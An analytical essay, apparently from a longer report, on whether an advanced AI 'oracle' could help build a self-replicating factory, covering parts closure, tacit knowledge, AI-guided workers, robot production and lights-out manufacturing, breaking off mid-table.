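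The auxons' chemistry is plausible, but turning the refined materials into working parts is a larger problem. Lackner and Wendt saw no conceptual difficulty in making rods, motors and computer chips from piles of metal and silicon, because automated factories already did similar work. Industry as a whole can do this, but those factories buy tools and parts from thousands of others. Freitas and Merkle credit the plan with a limited closure of process chemicals, but observe that it does not specify which elements the robots, furnaces, sensors or chip-making plant would contain.

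Later work on lunar machines follows the same approach to materials. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends using common rock-forming minerals and as few exotic materials as possible, and says that adding material from asteroids would allow full physical closure. If so, closure depends on the site as much as on the machine, and a design that achieves closure in one desert might need imports in another.

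### Why chips and precision parts are the hardest

Chips weigh almost nothing, but making them requires some of the most elaborate equipment in industry. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) notes that the first step in turning silica into semiconductor material takes temperatures above 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C). Later steps need highly controlled, sterile conditions and sophisticated quality checks. Each requirement adds machines to the factory, and many of those machines contain chips themselves. With parts like this, the list of missing components might grow faster than designers can shorten it.

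Ball bearings and precision instruments are also hard for the factory to make, because its machines must make them more accurately than most other products. The factory needs those instruments to catch errors that would otherwise build up from copy to copy.

The designer can try to do without the parts that are difficult to make. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery proposed a lunar factory that would use vacuum tubes instead of chips, because tubes can be made from nickel, tungsten, glass and a few alloys. Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores would replace rare-earth permanent magnets. Ellery's group had built motors with 3D-printed cores of plastic and iron particles, and had made motor coils by photolithography, but it had not yet produced a fully printed motor, and people still had to assemble the parts.

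The group had not printed any electronics either. It had used a circuit of two artificial neurons to steer a small rover around obstacles, and Ellery hoped to build larger such networks from tubes. The NASA design required far more computing, with about 16 billion bits needed to operate the factory and 272 billion to describe it. Simpler controls might need much less. Still, a factory without chips would lack most of the computing that would let it work without people, so improving parts closure this way could reduce information closure.

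Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, took a more gradual approach. They proposed landing a small set of machines that could not copy itself, and letting it build successively better ones. The first machines on the Moon would make crude alloys and use them to build a second generation 2.5 times as heavy for the same work. People would operate the early robots from Earth. Over six generations the industry would advance from something like the machinery of the 1700s to modern manufacturing, and it would gradually take over the production of its own electronics:

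- The third generation would make 90 percent of its electronics, but import the chips.
- The fourth would make 95 percent and build the first lithography machines, which print circuits on chips.
- The fifth would make 99 percent and produce its own chips, less dense than those from Earth.
- The sixth would make everything.

In the team's model, people would need to land only 12 to 41 tons of equipment, depending on how fast the industry grew. Landing 12 tons would lead to 156 tons of machinery with 60 humanoid robots, and landing 41 tons would lead to as much as 40,000 tons with 100,000 robots.

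Those results depend heavily on the industry learning to make electronics. In the first set of machines, electronics account for roughly 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tons, or 5 percent, the same share as the vitamin parts in the older studies. Even a 95 percent closed system would need large imports as it grew. Each of the first robots contains 15 kilograms of electronics, so 100,000 of them would need 1,500 tons, many times the total that the plan lands on the Moon. At the launch price of $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit that Metzger and colleagues used, and with four kilograms launched for each one landed, those electronics would cost $60 billion to deliver. The team found that even the chips alone would become too expensive within a few decades.

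Metzger and colleagues put the percentages for each generation into their model as targets, and the model does not test whether robots could meet them. The researchers expected that after another couple of decades of progress in robotics, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. They also left out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the early robots. Their work makes a strong case that a growing industry would need to make its own chips, but a much weaker case that it would be able to.

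### Buying the parts instead

A factory on Earth can buy parts it cannot make, such as motors. The best practical example is the RepRap, a low-cost 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes the first production version, from 2007, which used printed parts to join a frame of threaded steel rods. Most of the other parts came from hardware shops, the motors and electronics came from specialist suppliers, and people assembled the machine.

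The designers aimed for closure from the start. They rejected milling machines because cutting metal takes large forces and therefore a massive base, which would be difficult for the machine to copy. They also ruled out lasers and inkjet heads, which a printer probably couldn't make. Self-copying also complicated the nozzle assembly, because the part that melted the plastic had to be well insulated from the surrounding machine, much of which was made of the same plastic.

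Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, used one RepRap to print a set of parts and assembled them into a working copy. The copy then made one of its own parts, a modest but useful test of whether errors had built up. The original machine had printed 48 percent of the copy's parts by number, not counting fasteners. Sells thought a revised design could soon reach 67 percent, and that new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible plastic might raise this to 94 percent. Sells did not expect the machine to make motors, some electronics, cables or the heating element until the far future. The RepRap project later reported a figure of 70 percent and planned to print circuitry, but not chips.

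These are percentages of parts, so they can't be compared with NASA's percentages of mass. They also leave out assembly, which people did entirely by hand. Even 94 percent closure on this measure would not let a printer reproduce on its own.

Jones and colleagues argue that a self-replicating machine on Earth doesn't need to be fully independent, since almost every living thing depends on other species. They compared RepRap to clover and its users to bees. People assemble the machines in return for the useful things they make, just as bees pollinate clover in return for nectar. They estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRaps after two and a half years, equivalent to about twelve doublings from a single machine.

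This reply is convincing for a small system. A few thousand printers can use motors that are already made in bulk, which saves the designers an enormous amount of work. NASA's team made the same judgement when it suggested importing the last 5 to 10 percent, even for a factory on the Moon. The case for buying is even stronger on Earth, where nobody has to launch the parts.

A holder whose factories double every year soon needs more motors and chips than existing plants produce, and the suppliers must then build new plants with human labour. The human execution limit then applies to the suppliers and slows growth, as in the 400-ton example. Suppliers can also refuse to sell, which may inconvenience the holder but help anyone trying to keep control of the machines. RepRap also depends on its users for assembly, which is labour that the holder of an oracle hopes to save. A self-replicating factory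 could reasonably buy its chips for the first several doublings, but it would defeat the purpose if each copy needed many people to assemble it.

### One site or a whole industry

No single factory on Earth makes everything it contains, but industry as a whole does. A self-replicating production system could work the same way, with sites that trade freely and together make everything the network needs. Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" for this reason. They would put the lithography machines in one lunar laboratory and carry the chips to the other sites that needed them, which allows economies of scale and means that each site doesn't need its own chip plant.

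Turyshev accepts that settlements could pool their production and reserves, provided the network as a whole can cover its losses and growth. His figures suggest that the shift to local production might be gradual. A pilot plant making 100 tonnes of goods a year would take three years to commission and would still need imported inputs, but it would cut deliveries from Earth over ten years from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Making more locally also takes more energy. In a separate case with 1,000 residents, making equipment locally raises average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

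The argument for a network is persuasive, so a low closure figure for one site means little on its own. But widening the boundary also adds to what has to grow. If one chip plant can supply a thousand factories, the next thousand need a second plant. If machines can't build that plant, people have to, and the whole network can then grow only as fast as people add chip plants.

A network also makes the seed larger. A machine shop that buys its chips could be fairly small, while a seed that had to include chip-making, precision instruments and all the chemistry that supports them might resemble a substantial part of a national economy. This is why NASA and Metzger's team treated nearly full closure as far easier than full closure. How much closure a system needs depends on how isolated it will be. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) notes that a starship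 meant to replicate in another solar system would need 100 percent, since no supplier could reach it. A factory on Earth can start with much less, and its holder can postpone the chip plant until buying chips begins to limit growth.

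## From a written design to the first working factory

If a holder asked an oracle for a self-replicating factory, the oracle would reply with text, drawings and computer files. People would then have to build the seed from those files, using existing machines and suppliers. However unusual the design, this stage would look much like any other large industrial project. It has roughly eight overlapping steps.

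| Step | What the oracle can supply | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Required outputs, inputs and tolerances | Choose the goal, site and budget, and decide whether to trust the plan |
| Drawings | Plans for every part and building | Survey the site and check the plans against it |
| Process recipes | Temperatures, times and tool settings | Try the recipes on real materials and measure the results |
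| Control software | The code | Install it, connect the sensors and test it on the machines |
| Purchasing | Parts lists, possible suppliers, draft contracts | Sign, pay, inspect deliveries and accept or refuse substitutes |
| Construction | A schedule and instructions for each trade | Grant permits, dig, pour, weld and wire |
| Commissioning | A test plan and the readings to expect | Start the machines one by one and adjust them |
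| Fault-finding | A ranked list of likely causes | Look, measure, replace parts and report back |

The oracle could do most of the thinking in the first four steps, leaving people to check and test its work. From purchasing onwards, people provide nearly all the labour.

### The human execution limit applies first to the seed

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the seed takes 20,000 worker-years to build because it has to include machines that make machines, while an ordinary plant with the same useful output takes 2,000. Suppose also that the seed's copies need no further human work. A holder who wants five plants should build them the ordinary way, which would take 10,000 worker-years. At ten plants, the two routes need the same labour. A thousand plants would take two million worker-years by the ordinary route, and the seed would save 99 percent of that.

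This saving starts only once the seed works, and a delay sets the holder back more than it would with a single power station. If the system doubles once a year, the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, a seed that takes four years instead of two leaves the holder with a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have had at any later date.

People who can refuse to cooperate therefore have the most influence while the seed is being built. A regulator who withholds a permit at that stage can prevent everything that would have followed.

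### What the builders know and the drawings leave out

Even if every line of the design is correct, the builders might fail to make it work, because skilled people know things that nobody has written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses definitions by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, in which explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and copied, while tacit knowledge has not been put into that form and perhaps cannot be. How much an oracle could help depends on whether the missing knowledge can be put into words, because it could write down what people have merely failed to record but not what words cannot convey.

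Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with relevant experience, or had taken on someone who worked at one. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

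In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one cause of failure. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode, but not how far apart they should be. Builders who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the connecting lead so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

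Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties, and Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

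A document that gave the length of the lead and the true tolerance would have prevented both problems. The laser's developers could not write that document because they did not fully understand their own device. One scientist told Collins of having four contradictory theories of how it worked. Some also held details back for competitive reasons. An oracle that understood the laser and wanted to help would have neither limitation, so the study is weaker evidence against relying on a perfect written design than it first appears.

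Collins also makes the stronger claim that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate even in principle. For a factory, the practical version is easier to defend. Even a complete description of a good weld doesn't give a welder the steady hand needed to make one, and a design written in advance can't include the crack in one delivered casting or the damp in one corner of the site.

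Builders also change designs to suit what they can get. Collins mentions an unusually detailed later article on the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, then decided to use graphite electrodes instead of aluminium and to pay another firm to machine them. A seed with many thousands of parts would involve many such decisions, and each would take the builders a little further from the written design.

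Nuclear weapons programmes provide evidence from much larger projects. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would have to reinvent part of what the designers had known. They summarised the evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but their copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also took longer than the United States had, although several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

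As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so missing skills may not explain the four years. The example is still relevant to a seed, because even with an excellent description of the final product, the Soviet Union had most of an industry left to build.

A cleaner comparison might be the Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos. Their first two tests still failed, but they were deliberately trying new designs and materials rather than simply following instructions that should have worked.

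Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but it makes early failures more common, raises costs and lengthens the work. It seems reasonable to expect the same for the seed. A perfect written design would probably not be enough, but competent builders with money and time could learn what it left out.

The builders would then have to transfer what they learned to the machines. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built the technique into a standard machine, so users now need to learn only how to operate it. A self-replicating factory requires the same conversion for every skill used in building it. If a fitter learns to prevent jams by listening to a press, someone has to replace that skill with a sensor and a rule. In von Neumann's terms, anything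 the builders learn but do not add to the description φ(X) will be missing from every copy.

### Asking the oracle while the work goes on

Builders can tell an oracle what went wrong and ask again, which they can't do with a book, much as the laser builders telephoned one another. An oracle would also remain available as enquiries increased, whereas the British defence laboratory in Collins's study became less accessible.

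But the builders have to know what to ask. Collins found that some laboratories protected their secrets by answering every question truthfully and volunteering nothing, because visitors would not realise which details mattered. An oracle that answered only the literal question could cause the same failure without trying to deceive anyone. A builder with a capacitor on the bench has no reason to ask about its lead. The builder could ask what else to check, or send a photograph, but novices don't always think to do that.

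The largest controlled trial of this kind took place in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with no human instruction except on safety. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

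The results for separate tasks were more encouraging. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, notes that the team deliberately made conditions very challenging.

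Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know which follow-up question to ask. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Better models should reduce those errors, and much stronger ones have appeared since 2025. It is less clear that they would stop novices from leaving out important details.

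Other evidence from laboratories is more favourable to the oracle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models had overtaken PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Manual skill may still be a separate bottleneck from advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos, observes that the main barrier for such people is often skill rather than knowledge.

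An AI that watches the work can help even when workers don't know to ask. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in a Harvard cleanroom in which workers wore a headset that streamed video to a group of AI models. The models compared each action with the written procedure and with recordings of experts doing the same step, then displayed guidance in the worker's view. This is close to what builders of a seed would want, since the workers were doing real fabrication with unpredictable machines.

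One task was spin-coating, in which a spinning wafer spreads liquid into a thin film. Novices who had only the operating manual could not complete the procedure, and some produced no continuous film. Novices with the headset completed it and got the thickness within the target range on their first attempt. In plasma etching, guided novices performed as well as a typical experienced user. The system also recognised four kinds of serious error, such as opening the chamber too early, with 96 percent average accuracy.

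The comparison with a manual makes the system look better than it would against the usual training, because most new cleanroom users learn from a colleague. The guidance also relied on recordings of experts, and nobody is yet an expert on a machine that an oracle has just invented. But much of the work on a seed would be ordinary wiring, welding and machining, which plenty of experts could demonstrate, so this might matter less than it seems.

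The Harvard system could also revise a plan that did not work. When the researchers used it to work out how to make soft probes that record from the brain, it proposed floating a thin rubbery layer free and transferring it onto the device. The layer proved too hard to handle, so the system suggested a different transfer method, which worked. In a separate test, it found suitable spin-coating settings with two measurements instead of twelve. Lin and colleagues argue that people can learn some of how materials behave only by physically working with them. A more capable oracle might predict more of this behaviour, but their results suggest that good advice reduces trial and error without eliminating it.

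### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar treat this kind of guidance as the first stage of an industrial explosion, before robots replace manual workers. They expect it to come early because it needs only AI that can plan, observe and advise, not new robots. They think it could spread quickly in principle, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

Davidson and Hadshar get their rough tenfold estimate by multiplying a doubling from better workers, a tripling from raising ordinary firms to the level of the best, and a doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs, then rounding the product from 12 to 10. For the first factor, they cite studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and note that American labourers earn from $13 to $26 an hour. By choosing a doubling, they assume that AI can lift the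 average worker to the top of the range in those studies. They defend rounding this factor up to 2 on the grounds that AI might take people beyond today's best.

The available measurements of individual gains are smaller than a doubling. The consultancy BCG says a European rail operator gave maintenance technicians headsets with BCG's software, and within a month experienced workers became 20 percent more efficient and newer ones nearly 30 percent. BCG was reporting on its own product, without a control group, and human experts provided some of the guidance by video. The 1.4-fold estimate from the biology trial measures the chance of success rather than output per hour. These figures don't rule out a doubling with better AI, but they aren't good evidence for one.

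Novices seem to gain more than experienced workers, and that could matter more to a holder than the average gain. If guidance let less experienced people safely do part of a pipefitter's work, it would relieve shortages like the one at Vogtle even if the best pipefitters became no faster.

The threefold gain for organisations is harder to judge. A top firm may have newer machines, better staff or a product that sells for more, and advice alone can't supply those immediately. Better staff would also count twice, once in each of the first two factors. But adding workers at Vogtle didn't raise output, which suggests that badly organised projects may have a lot to gain. The last factor would help a whole economy more than a single holder, who could hire former office workers but would still have to train them.

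If the extra workers are left out, Davidson and Hadshar's figures imply a sixfold gain in output per worker. A seed that would normally take 30,000 worker-years would then take 5,000. If individuals improved by 30 percent and organisations only doubled their output, the gain would be 2.6-fold and the seed would take about 11,500 worker-years. The second set of figures is only an illustration, but it seems safer to plan with.

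AI use in factories is still fairly low. Holmes (2026), in *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, cites a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies with American operations, in which 29 percent reported using AI or machine learning at the facility or network level. Holmes argues that companies should involve shop-floor workers in choosing these systems, and that a qualified person should interpret the AI's information and remain responsible for important decisions.

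That advice becomes harder to follow as guidance gets faster. A worker who receives a new instruction every few seconds has little time to check it or decide against it. The AI would technically still only be giving advice, but human review of its instructions would be much weaker.

### What robot factories suggest about building a seed

Even well-directed workers need somewhere to work and machines to install. The best recent figures on how long it takes to provide these come from the research organisation Epoch AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly manufacturers could expand if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work. It assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion without direction from a superintelligent AI, and it mostly sets aside the possibility of robots building robots.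 Its figures are a useful baseline for the seed because they describe what people can do without an oracle.

By one estimate, a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China with strong demand and unlimited money, although ten to twelve months is more usual. The best example cited is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory would take two years or more, and converting an existing plant can be faster. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

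These times include installing and testing the production line, which is much of the work. But Tesla and Ford already knew how to make cars, and their suppliers already made the parts and machine tools. Someone with an oracle's design would have neither advantage for anything new in the factory. So six to nine months is closer to a minimum for the seed than a forecast.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate. Production had been doubling every six months, but they consider that trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Making 10 million a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, at 2,000 per plant, and running them would take another 40,000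 to 120,000.

Those numbers are small for such a large output. Forty thousand builders is fewer than five Vogtle sites would need at their peak. However, the floor space estimate depends on a single American factory, Agility's RoboFab, reaching 60 percent of its target of 10,000 robots a year, and it currently makes 150 to 500. RoboFab also plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that density, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers, more than six times the 120,000 at the top of the range. Denain and Rivière expect economies of scale to reduce the number of workers needed, which is plausible, but the true figure could still be well above 120,000.

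More importantly, the 40,000 builders would put up factories that assemble robots, not the plants that supply those factories. Denain and Rivière found that most components, including cameras, batteries and bearings, are already plentiful. The tightest constraint is high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid in their model needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if the entire supply went to humanoids.

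This ceiling would hardly affect the seed. If the seed used 10,000 humanoids, an arbitrary but generous number, it would need 2 percent of the world's annual supply of those reducers. The ceiling would matter later, when the copies needed robots of their own and the system had to make reducers or wait for its suppliers to expand. Reducers are much easier than chips to make inside the factory, since their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and their production needs no cleanroom. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged, human manufacturers could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

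They also looked at how quickly production has grown in emergencies. Their figures give the factor by which annual output grew each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
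| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière put the range for the most comparable cases at 1.4 to 2.2, but are unsure whether this is too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. Demand for a machine that could replace manual workers might exceed demand for anything in the table. However, wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which a private holder could not do and a state might find hard in peacetime.

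Synthetic rubber seems the closest comparison for a seed, although it grew the fastest. The rubber programme had to create an industry from almost nothing, whereas American car makers could convert existing factories to military production. This took four years, even with huge government spending and the urgency of war. A seed made mostly of familiar machines might be quicker, especially in China and with an oracle preventing mistakes. A seed that needed new chemistry, new machine tools and its own supply of parts could well take longer.

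Once the seed worked, the builders would also have to test whether it could copy itself, which they wouldn't need to do for an ordinary factory. They would let it build a second factory and record every time a person stepped in to clear a jam, adjust a tool or replace a part. Each intervention would reveal something missing from the design or the machines. If the second factory needed its own crew of experienced fitters, the human execution limit would apply to that factory too, and to every one after it. The test would last as long as it takes to make one full copy, so if replication took a year, the holder would wait another year to learn whether the seed could reproduce.

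## Running a factory without people

Most automated factories still need a small staff every day to deal with whatever interrupts the machines' repetitive work. A self-replicating factory would have to handle those interruptions by itself, both during ordinary production and while building and wiring the next copy.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

Automatic machine tools can cut metal for hours unattended, but their cutting edges wear out. In some machining cells, an operator replaces the carbide inserts (the small tips that do the cutting) once or twice a shift, and may then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the parts back to the right size. Some metal comes off in long strings that tangle around the tool, and someone may have to clear them every 15 minutes. A chip trapped under the next part tilts it, so the machine cuts it in the wrong place. Dirt on a good part can produce a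 bad measurement, and the machine then changes a correct setting and spoils the next part or two.

Other jobs come up less often but need more judgement. Maintenance workers replace bearings before they fail, inspectors decide whether a scratch matters, and buyers find another supplier when a delivery is late. If the software loses the measurements from a production run, someone has to measure a hundred parts again. Engineers redesign whatever keeps breaking. A robot with badly routed cables, for example, will keep wearing them out until someone reroutes them.

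A robot arm with good enough software could probably do most of this. But there are many different small jobs, and neglecting one can stop the rest. If a line had 100 machines in a row with no stock between them, and each was ready 99 percent of the time independently of the others, the whole line would run only 37 percent of the time.

Companies automate anyway, because a cell that needs frequent attention can still produce more than manual work would. They have much less reason to remove the last few workers, who cost little compared with the machines they look after. The scarcity of unstaffed factories is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could build one. But a holder would be attempting something that ordinary industry has had little reason to perfect.

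### Lights-out factories and robots that build robots

A "lights-out" factory or production line can run in the dark because nobody is there. The most famous example is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots and machine-tool controllers. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) described a new factory that relied mainly on robots to handle parts at the machine tools and assemble them into servo motors. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) cites an estimate that FANUC's robots build 50 more robots every 24 hours and can run untended for up to 30 days. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, gives the same figures.

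FANUC's own *Introduction of Factories* is more modest, describing machining factories that can run unmanned "for long hours, including nights and weekends". Robots carry out every step in making servo amplifiers, which power the motors, and finished robots go automatically to a test area. But people work alongside robots to assemble the spindles of one machine tool and the heavy parts of moulding and wire-cutting machines. People also do system design, programming, preventive maintenance and supervision, according to Industrial Automation India. A factory that runs unattended for a month may still need a large staff to prepare for the run and make repairs afterwards.

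The figure of 50 robots a day also cannot be FANUC's total output. The International Federation of Robotics' *FANUC produces 750000th robot* puts output at about 8,000 a month, or more than 260 a day, with thousands of robots working on the production lines. At that rate, FANUC probably takes only several weeks to build as many robots as it uses. This suggests that assembling robots would not be the slowest part of replication. But robots are only one part of a factory, and although FANUC makes its own motors, castings, plastic parts and cabinets, its list of factories includes no steelworks or chip plant.

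Smaller firms show more clearly what the remaining people do. Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic parts, had run machines lights out for 18 years when Machine Design described it. Workers set up the lathes during the day and check that they are cutting properly, and the lathes then run all night and all weekend. Robots collect the finished parts and pass them to cameras for inspection. The system can also correct for tool wear or shut off a machine with a broken tool.

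In the early years, a machine that stopped at night phoned an employee, who had to get up and restart it. Operators now check an app and decide whether the fault is worth a trip to work. If the machine had only two hours of material left, they may leave it until morning. A self-replicating factory would need some other way to decide which faults to deal with, and to physically deal with them.

This sort of automation can greatly reduce staffing without eliminating it. The machine-tool maker Mazak aimed to run one robot-loaded turning centre unmanned for 720 hours, or a month. That machine and a manually loaded one replaced three older machines and doubled the area's capacity, while the number of operators per shift fell from two to one.

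Many of these systems leave problems for people to deal with later. Modern Machine Shop describes a cell that quarantines the part if a tool breaks or wears down, which lets it run unattended for eight hours at a time. Jerry Perez of FANUC's American branch told Machine Design that nobody had yet built software to choose a different maintenance diagram after a fault and turn it into new machine instructions. Current AI models could probably write such instructions, but a robot would still have to reach into the machine and do the work.

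### What general-purpose robots could do by late 2026

Conventional factory robots repeat programmed movements. To replace maintenance workers and fitters, a factory needs robots that can handle varied jobs, and these are improving quickly from a low level. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but considered this a smaller problem than transfer, the ability to manage new objects and tasks without retraining. Robots already picked varied items reliably in warehouses, but most robotic assembly was still confined to the laboratory. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a computer case, and furniture assembly was at an early research stage. Both tasks are fairly similar to assembling a new machine.

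*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), one of the more careful measurements of robot speed, tested four publicly available AI models on a real robot arm. The models had to move spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. The best models took about seven times as long as people operating the same arm remotely. A supervisor had to trigger a safety stop in 4.2 percent of runs with each of the two best models, and in 18.6 percent with the weakest.

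Because people did much better with the same arm, most of the shortfall must come from the software, which is the part an oracle could most easily improve. The test also used the models' default training settings and only about 13 hours of demonstrations, so a company that tuned a model for one job might do considerably better.

Results from working factories are less complete. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours. The targets were 84 seconds for each cycle of three parts, correct placement in more than 99 percent of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. Figure does not report how often the robots met them. The totals average one cycle per 150 seconds of running time, although the robots may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. Assembly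 Magazine says the pilot used only two robots. In August 2026 BMW's logistics head, Ulrich Wieland, said of the Figure humanoid on trial at the plant that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

The Chinese company Xiaomi published more useful reliability figures for a robot that loads nuts in its car factory. Over four months its success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 percent, compared with 99 percent for people, so it still failed twice as often as a person (钟, *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」*, July 2026). In two newer jobs, sorting console panels and folding boxes for return, the success rate had reached 90 percent. By November the robot had worked its first eight-hour shift, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026).

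A robot can be reliable but too slow. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the sewing-technology firm Aitu separated pieces of fabric with a 97 percent success rate, for one fabric and product type. Yet in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), Aitu's chief executive put their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a human worker's. On a narrower job, another company's robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids could perform individual processes well but could not run a whole production flow without people.

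Robots have quickly become faster at sorting packages. The Figure demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed ran at about a quarter of an average worker's speed. By May 2026 a newer Figure robot was sorting about 1,250 packages an hour, and Live in the Future calculates that over a full year it would sort 23 percent more packages than a human crew. Specialised equipment is faster still, at 2,500 to 3,200 items an hour according to Plus One Robotics, which sells it.

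Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. That seems right for a car factory. But a self-replicating factory must be able to make every kind of machine it uses, so a slower robot that can do twenty jobs might be a reasonable choice.

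An unstaffed factory most needs robots that can handle unfamiliar situations, which is their least developed ability. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, up from 9 percent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. A factory is much tidier than a home, but a jam or a burst pipe is unfamiliar almost by definition. Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer, told 潮新闻 that handling abnormal situations is one of three problems humanoids must solve before they can really start work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most humanoids were still in laboratories and showrooms in October.

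### Three ways to run the plant

The holder could give the factory fixed programs, let people relay its problems to the oracle, or put an autonomous AI in charge.

| Method | Faults it can handle | Response to a new kind of fault | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
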